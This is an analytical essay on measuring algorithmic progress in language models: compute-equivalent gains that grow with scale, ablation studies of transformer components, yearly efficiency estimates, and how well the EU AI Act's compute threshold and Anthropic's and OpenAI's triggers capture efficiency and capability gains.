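A faster kernel, a sparse model and a longer chain of thought improve different things, so comparing them requires a common unit. The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an innovation's benefit as a multiple of training compute. Some innovations can't sensibly be measured this way. For those that can, a single multiple can still mislead, because the same innovation may be worth far more to a company with a large budget than to one with a small budget.

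### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute. If the old method needs C FLOPs to reach a certain loss and the new one needs C / f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C). The table uses made-up numbers for two methods whose loss can approach the same floor.

| Loss above the floor | FLOPs, old method | FLOPs, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5× |
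| 1.52 | 10²⁰ | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 16× |
| 1.15 | 10²² | 2 × 10²⁰ | 50× |

On a chart with logarithmic axes, each method gives a straight line. The new method's line is steeper, so the gain varies with scale instead of staying constant, as it would if the lines were parallel.

A university group that tested the new method would report a gain of 5×, a large company testing it on larger models would report 50×, and both would be right. If a company adopts the new method once and then trains a larger model every year, its measured gain over the old method will keep growing without any further invention.

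### Swapping out the parts of a transformer

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible. The figures here come from their 2026 revision of results first published in November 2025.

Researchers started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. For each version, they measured the compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3.

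| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each sub-layer | Normalizing them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Fixed sine waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU neurons | GeLU neurons | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

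Multiplying the separate gains together, along with the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7×. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9×. Four changes made to transformers since 2017 had a predicted combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so replacing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributes.

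These small multiples are rough estimates. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7×. But even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers, the total at this scale is about 76×, far short of 22,000×.

### The gap between LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

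With the loss floor set at 1.9, the transformer's loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067), where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the transformer's gain over it by 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about 1.9. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern one's, so the changes since 2017 seem to be worth about the same multiple of compute at every scale.

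### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent gain they identified came from correcting the rule for dividing computing power (C) between model size, measured in parameters (N), and training data, measured in tokens (D). In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computing power for a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that N and D should grow about equally. Later studies traced the earlier error to small test models, to leaving out the parameters that represent tokens, and to a warm-up period that was the same length for every model.

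Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the error from the formula fitted for Chinchilla:

loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

With 10²³ FLOPs, the 2020 rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.12. The formula's best split is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, with a loss of 2.00. A developer using the best split could have reached 2.12 with 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs, so correcting the rule is equivalent to having about 7× as much computing power at this scale. The gain is 1.8× at 10²¹ FLOPs and almost nothing at 10¹⁹. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

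### Extrapolating to 2023

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare by counting doublings.

| Source of the gain | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 1.9 |
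| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the doublings. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the gain from all the algorithmic progress of the period could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law gives over a decade.

The table extrapolates to about 100,000 times the compute used to train the largest LSTM, which was about 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the usual rule of thumb. Even the 29-fold gap probably involves some extrapolation, because by the fitted curve an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to reach that loss. With the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed, the total would fall from 3,360× to 485× if the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, and rise to 35,860× if it were 25 percent larger. In both cases, the scale-dependent changes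 would still account for most of the total.

The result also depends on the use of a plain, single-layer LSTM. A two-layer version did worse, but researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. ParaRNN's adapted LSTMs slightly outperformed a transformer at 7 billion parameters, which suggests that a better recurrent baseline would shrink the gap considerably. However, every training text was only 128 tokens long, too short to show the transformer's full advantage at using distant tokens. FLOP counts also leave out how poorly an ordinary LSTM uses a GPU.

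Gundlach and colleagues point out that the choice of baseline can determine whether there is any progress to measure. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all compared with ordinary transformers if mixture-of-experts is worth a constant 2×. That assumption is doubtful, since Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts also rises with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare new methods with their own from a few months earlier. If so, growth in scale inflates their figures very little.

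### Is FlashAttention's gain independent of scale?

Sanderson and colleagues sort innovations into two classes. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even hurt, until models are large. They tested some of each by training versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps. The table shows each innovation's compute-equivalent gain over a version without it.

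| Change | Class | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query and sparse attention went from harmful to roughly neutral, as their class predicts. But the combined gain of the three "independent" changes fell by almost half when it should have stayed the same. Sparse attention's gain in the larger model is also inconsistent with its loss. It reached a lower loss (3.418) than the baseline (3.542), so by the researchers' own definition its gain should have been at least 1. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the classification, which rests mainly on published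 results. Published results are also the only basis for classing the transformer and mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent, since Sanderson and colleagues had no LSTM to compare the transformer with and did not train a mixture-of-experts model.

FlashAttention's gain is about 1 because it doesn't reduce the number of FLOPs or training steps, so Sanderson and colleagues report its speed separately. It cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model (a 1.28x speedup) and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one (1.51x). Measured by training time, even FlashAttention helped the larger model more.

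Calling FlashAttention "compute-independent" is reasonable for short texts, where it makes training faster with any amount of compute. The label fits its effect on context length poorly, because the memory it saves is decisive only for long texts, which take a lot of compute to train on. Sanderson and colleagues class sparse attention as compute-dependent because it matters most for very long texts, which can be handled only with a lot of compute. By the same reasoning, FlashAttention's contribution to long context windows is compute-dependent too.

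That contribution may have no finite multiple. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain is undefined if the old method stops improving before it reaches the target. A model that reads only 2,048 tokens at a time can't use a definition 50,000 tokens back, however much compute goes into training it.

### How fast algorithms improve

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that much of the progress since 2018 doesn't fit this kind of measurement. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that his numbers are guesses.

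| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself | Probably under 10× since 2018 |
| Methods for long context windows | Very important, but he can't put a number on it |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Perhaps 20× over a hasty first version, 3× over a later one |
| Better training data | Important, size unknown |
| Reasoning, human feedback, images and tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

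FlashAttention and low-precision arithmetic are forms of hardware tuning, whose potential gains are limited. Byrnes also warns against counting such work twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60 percent busy, then buys more, and the figure falls to 40 percent because the chips now wait for each other. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60, they could fairly claim a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60 percent of their rated speed has already included that gain. Byrnes suspects that such double counting lies behind the guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000× over seven years.

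As a check, Byrnes compares the costs of training GPT-2 and a model built with the program nanochat. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. He divides the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from better data. Other divisions would fit the total equally well.

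Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at a much faster rate. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score and related it to training compute, F:

score = k × log F + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Within a family of models trained the same way, only F changes. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Raising the score that much with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as many FLOPs.

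The estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply about 20× a year, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues also assume the gain is the same at every scale and say they lack the data to test this. So some of the sixfold rate could come from older innovations that help more as scale increases. An Epoch AI newsletter puts the rate at about 10× a year once all later training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year for matching an earlier model's level.

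Better data explains part of the difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer data was equivalent to a 12× increase in compute, and the newer recipes to a 3.7× increase. These multiply to 44×, or about 1.9× a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
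|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core algorithm since 2018, without the transformer | about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | about 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Architecture and recipe, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Everything that raises benchmark scores | 6× |

The estimates rise as they cover more, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms, not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that training compute is a worse guide to the pace of frontier progress than outsiders expected. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most algorithmic progress is a by-product of larger training runs. Epoch AI raises the same difficulty, noting that capabilities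 improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. McCandlish's claim is compatible with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, because their study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

### What training loss leaves out

Gundlach and colleagues measured performance by loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining loss should be the standard measure of progress, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. OpenAI's losses partly support his view. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast. The first major mathematical results also came during this faster decline, from a model with a loss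 of about 0.76.

But models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in a reply to Pachocki that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures from his reply, which compare OpenAI's losses with an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
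|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text much better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. o1 and o3 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which comes after developers measure pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a chain of thought does not lower the loss. Measured by loss alone, the compute-equivalent gain from learning to reason would be 1. Gundlach and colleagues cite a benchmark-based estimate of about 10, but the models also use far more compute to answer each question.

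A longer context window may lower the loss only slightly, because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a contract has 100,000 tokens, and 50 of them depend on a definition near the beginning. A model whose window is too short to include the definition might have a loss of 5 on each of those tokens, compared with 0.1 for a model whose window includes it. The average loss then differs by 50 × 4.9 / 100,000, or about 0.0025. By the Chinchilla formula, a developer with a budget of 10²³ FLOPs could lower the loss by that much with about 5 percent more compute. The longer window would therefore count as a gain of 1.05×, although only the model that has it can interpret the contract correctly.

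This measure doesn't capture reductions in inference cost, because a model's loss doesn't depend on how much each token costs to generate. Speculative decoding therefore has a gain of exactly 1. Rounding a finished model's weights to 3 bits usually raises its loss slightly, so the gain is below 1, however much cheaper the model becomes to run.

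## Whether efficiency and capability can be told apart

Speculative decoding has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, but it can make a large model fast enough for spoken conversation. Whether to call that an efficiency improvement or a new capability depends on what people could have done without it. The table compares the main cases on that point.

| Case | Same function as before? | Limit lifted | Could the old method have got there with more money? | What else it took |
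|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards, 2009–2012 | Yes | Training time | Yes, with thousands of processor cores | Large image collections, dropout |
| Transformer | No | Steps that must run in order | Often not, because extra chips don't shorten them | Larger models, more text |
| FlashAttention | Yes, apart from rounding | Memory and time for the score matrix | Mostly, with more GPUs | Position encodings, training on long documents |
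| Sparse attention and smaller caches | No | Cache memory, arithmetic on long texts | Up to a point, by splitting texts among GPUs | Training on long documents, training to reason |
| Low-precision training | Nearly | Arithmetic speed | Yes | Chips built for short numbers |
| Mixture-of-experts | No | Arithmetic per token | Probably, with 2.5 to 4 times the compute | Load balancing, memory for every expert |
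| Cheaper inference | Yes for batching and speculative decoding, no for distillation | Price and waiting time | The price yes, the wait only in part | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
| Kernels found by AI systems | Yes | Usually a few percent of total running time | Yes | A test that rejects wrong results |

The transformer, sparse attention and mixture-of-experts changed what the network computes, so their results can differ from the old network's for reasons other than efficiency. The other cases are closer to pure speedups.

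### A speedup as a discount

On one view, efficiency and capability are clearly distinct. OpenAI defined algorithmic efficiency as reducing the compute needed to train a specific capability, which holds the capability fixed. A faster program that gives the same output can't make a model better at a task. The transformer that Dao and colleagues tested on Pathfinder scored 72.7 percent with or without FlashAttention, and a developer with enough extra GPUs could have matched the speedup. Kernels found by AI systems fit this view best. One from AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, and Google could have got the same result by using about 1 percent more chips.

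The view fails when time is the limit and the steps have to run in order. Suppose a recurrent network needs 50 microseconds per token to read a text and compute the corrections to its weights, and training takes a million rounds of correction. With texts of 100,000 tokens, each round takes 5 seconds and the whole run takes 58 days. With texts of a million tokens, the run takes 19 months, longer than the 14 to 15 months that Sevilla and colleagues consider sensible. Doubling the number of chips would let a company process more texts in parallel, but each round would take just as long.

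Someone who thinks efficiency and capability can be sharply separated can reply that the transformer is a different network, so it was never purely a speedup. That reply is harder to make about ParaRNN, which computes nearly the same states as a step-by-step program up to 665 times as fast. Adding chips to the step-by-step program would not have produced a comparable speedup. More funding could have supported the search for such a method, but the result would still have been an efficiency innovation.

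Memory limits are easier to overcome with money. By three.dev's estimate, a model processing a million tokens in 2022 would have needed the memory of about 1,700 H100s, fewer GPUs than DeepSeek used to train V3. But the GPUs would have been inefficient, because according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the original transformer's memory demands leave a chip doing almost no useful work once the input exceeds a fairly short length.

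Sometimes a developer cannot get more hardware by spending more. Frieder's contest entry had to run on 96 gigabytes of GPU memory, whatever its developer could afford. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and blaming the bans on shipments of advanced chips. Under such a ban, efficient training can produce results that a larger budget would not make possible.

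A speedup only saves money if developers could get the same result by buying more of whatever is scarce. They usually can with faster kernels and low precision, and often can with FlashAttention, but they can't reduce the number of sequential steps by buying more hardware.

### When the budget decides what exists

The opposite view is that efficiency and capability can't be told apart. Every developer has a budget, so a model that nobody can afford to train doesn't get built. It makes no difference to would-be users whether the model was impossible or too expensive. If something counts as a capability only when someone will pay what it costs, then a large enough cut in cost creates a new capability.

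Greater efficiency alone does not always produce a new capability. FlashAttention made Path-X fit in memory, but transformers did well on it only after Amos and colleagues changed the model and its training. R1-Zero learned to reason through AIME problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got much better at using a million tokens once it reasoned before answering, both without a change in compute per token.

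Trends across many models are harder to interpret. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. But Epoch AI notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and inference compute within the same few months, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

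One of the four measures in that analysis, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. That would fit the idea that cheap tokens help only where training has taught a model to use them, but the five-attempt limit also leaves less room for extra computation to help.

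The claim that new capabilities depend on affordability is useful if it means that affordability is necessary but not sufficient, so a model may still lack an ability after the price has fallen. Someone who sees no distinction between efficiency and capability could answer that new training methods also cost money, because researchers find them by running experiments and can run more of them when computing is cheaper. This is true, and R1-Zero's 5.3 million practice answers had to be affordable. But if "affordable" includes the cost of discovering any missing idea, then whatever does not exist is unaffordable by definition, and calling a capability unaffordable does not explain why it is missing.

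### One innovation, different developers

A third position is that whether an innovation counts as an efficiency gain or a new capability depends on the budget and the date. Suppose a result costs c with the old method, the innovation gives a speedup of s, and the budget is B. If c ≤ B, the innovation is a saving. If c / s ≤ B < c, it brings a new capability within reach. If B < c / s, it changes nothing yet.

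For example, suppose that sparsity cuts the cost of training by a factor of 3 and that a model like DeepSeek-V3 costs $5.6 million to train. An equally good dense model would then cost about $17 million.

| Developer's budget | What sparsity does |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Saves about $11 million |
| $10 million | Makes the model affordable |
| $2 million | Nothing yet |

The date matters because costs keep falling. If other improvements cut training costs threefold a year, the dense model would fit the $10 million budget after about six months. From then on, sparsity would be a saving for that developer as well.

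The developer with $100 million could also use the savings to train a better model than any before it. Epoch AI calls this the performance effect, and calls the spread of an existing level of performance to more developers the access effect. Some innovations mainly have one of these effects. Distillation mainly widens access, because a small model learns from a larger one that already exists. DeepSeek's latent attention, load balancing and shared experts should also improve the largest models.

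The speedup from an efficiency innovation can grow with the compute budget. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, mixture-of-experts gives a 1.1× speedup in a run of 10²⁰ FLOPs and a 4× speedup in a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs. An innovation that saves a university laboratory little could therefore let a large company build a model it could not otherwise afford.

OpenAI described a similar pattern over time, in which a new capability typically takes a lot of compute at first and later refinements make it much cheaper. On ARC-AGI-1, for instance, a score of about 88 percent cost $4,560 a puzzle in December 2024 and 67 cents in 2026. The later improvements saved money for OpenAI, which had already paid the original price, and gave almost everyone else a new capability.

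This position explains the cases best, but it needs two qualifications. The budget has to include time and access to chips as well as money, or the position wouldn't account for the recurrent networks and the export bans. The developer must also have everything else the task requires, such as suitable data and a training method that works. If no budget would let the old method reach the result, as when a definition lies outside a model's context window, c has no finite value and the innovation brings a new capability at every budget.

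### The 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act

Some laws use training compute as a sign of what a model can do. The European Union's rule presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs in total (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

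The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pretraining, according to a recital of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, quotes the definition of a FLOP as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The definition does not mention the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one.

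The threshold therefore still works fairly well for innovations that only make arithmetic faster. A run that finishes in half the time still uses the same number of FLOPs, and a developer who uses the saved time for more training adds to the total. This applies to low precision, kernels found by AI systems and FlashAttention.

A legal threshold of 10²⁵ training FLOPs does not account for innovations that reduce the FLOPs a model needs. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a third of the threshold. An equally good dense model would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ if sparsity cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, and 1.3 × 10²⁵ if the factor is 4. If the factor is more than about 3, sparsity alone kept a model of that quality below the threshold. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the total, but for R1-Zero it added only roughly half a percent to V3's compute, so the resulting ability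 to reason would not have changed the model's legal status.

A fixed compute figure also goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOPs today will take 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year. If it falls 16-fold a year, the lower end of the range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the model will take 6 × 10²³.

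The law partly allows for this. Compute creates only a presumption, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if technical evaluations show high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but does not specify whether to raise or lower them. The compute threshold would have to fall to keep catching models at a fixed level of ability, but it might have to rise to single out only the most advanced models as more developers pass it.

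Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train raises a similar problem for international agreements. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes training after pretraining and calls the disclosure bad news for proposals that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If strong models need less compute, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may be able to train them. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure says only "most".

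### Effective compute and other triggers

Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so it would include some of what the EU's number leaves out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used this measure from September 2023 until February 2026. The first version required new evaluations each time effective compute grew fourfold, and the October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months. A sparse design that made training 2.5 times as efficient would not have triggered an assessment by itself, but it would have if raw compute had also grown 1.6-fold.

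Such a trigger is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, and loss barely changes when a model gains a longer context window or learns to reason. The six-month rule covered improvements like these, which are hard to express as compute.

Anthropic has since dropped the trigger. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company commits to a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

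The idea of effective compute still appears in a footnote, which explains how Anthropic would recognise a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 9×. A year at double the pace would bring as much progress as two normal years, or 81× (9 × 9).

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed another trigger. He wants developers to agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a FLOP count, pretraining loss reflects improvements in architecture and data. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit.

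A limit on loss would also miss most of the gain from reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that Anthropic warns such a limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

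The table applies the EU's threshold and the old and new Anthropic triggers to the cases.

| Change | 10²⁵ FLOPs | Fourfold effective compute | Judged "significantly more capable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels, low precision | Catches only the extra training they pay for | Catches only the extra training they pay for | Catches any large gain in ability |
| Mixture-of-experts | Misses the gain | Catches it if the total reaches 4× | Catches a large gain |
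| Longer context window | Mostly misses it | Mostly misses it if measured by loss | Catches it if the tests use long texts |
| Training to reason | Mostly misses it | Depends on the measure | Catches it |
| More attempts with a finished model | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if testers pay for as many attempts as users will |

The last column covers the most cases but relies on Anthropic's own judgement. None of the three triggers applies when an existing ability becomes cheap. A model that solves the same puzzles at a fraction of the price may be no more capable than its predecessor, even though far more people can use it. Anthropic's regular risk reports would still cover it, since they include every model the company has released.
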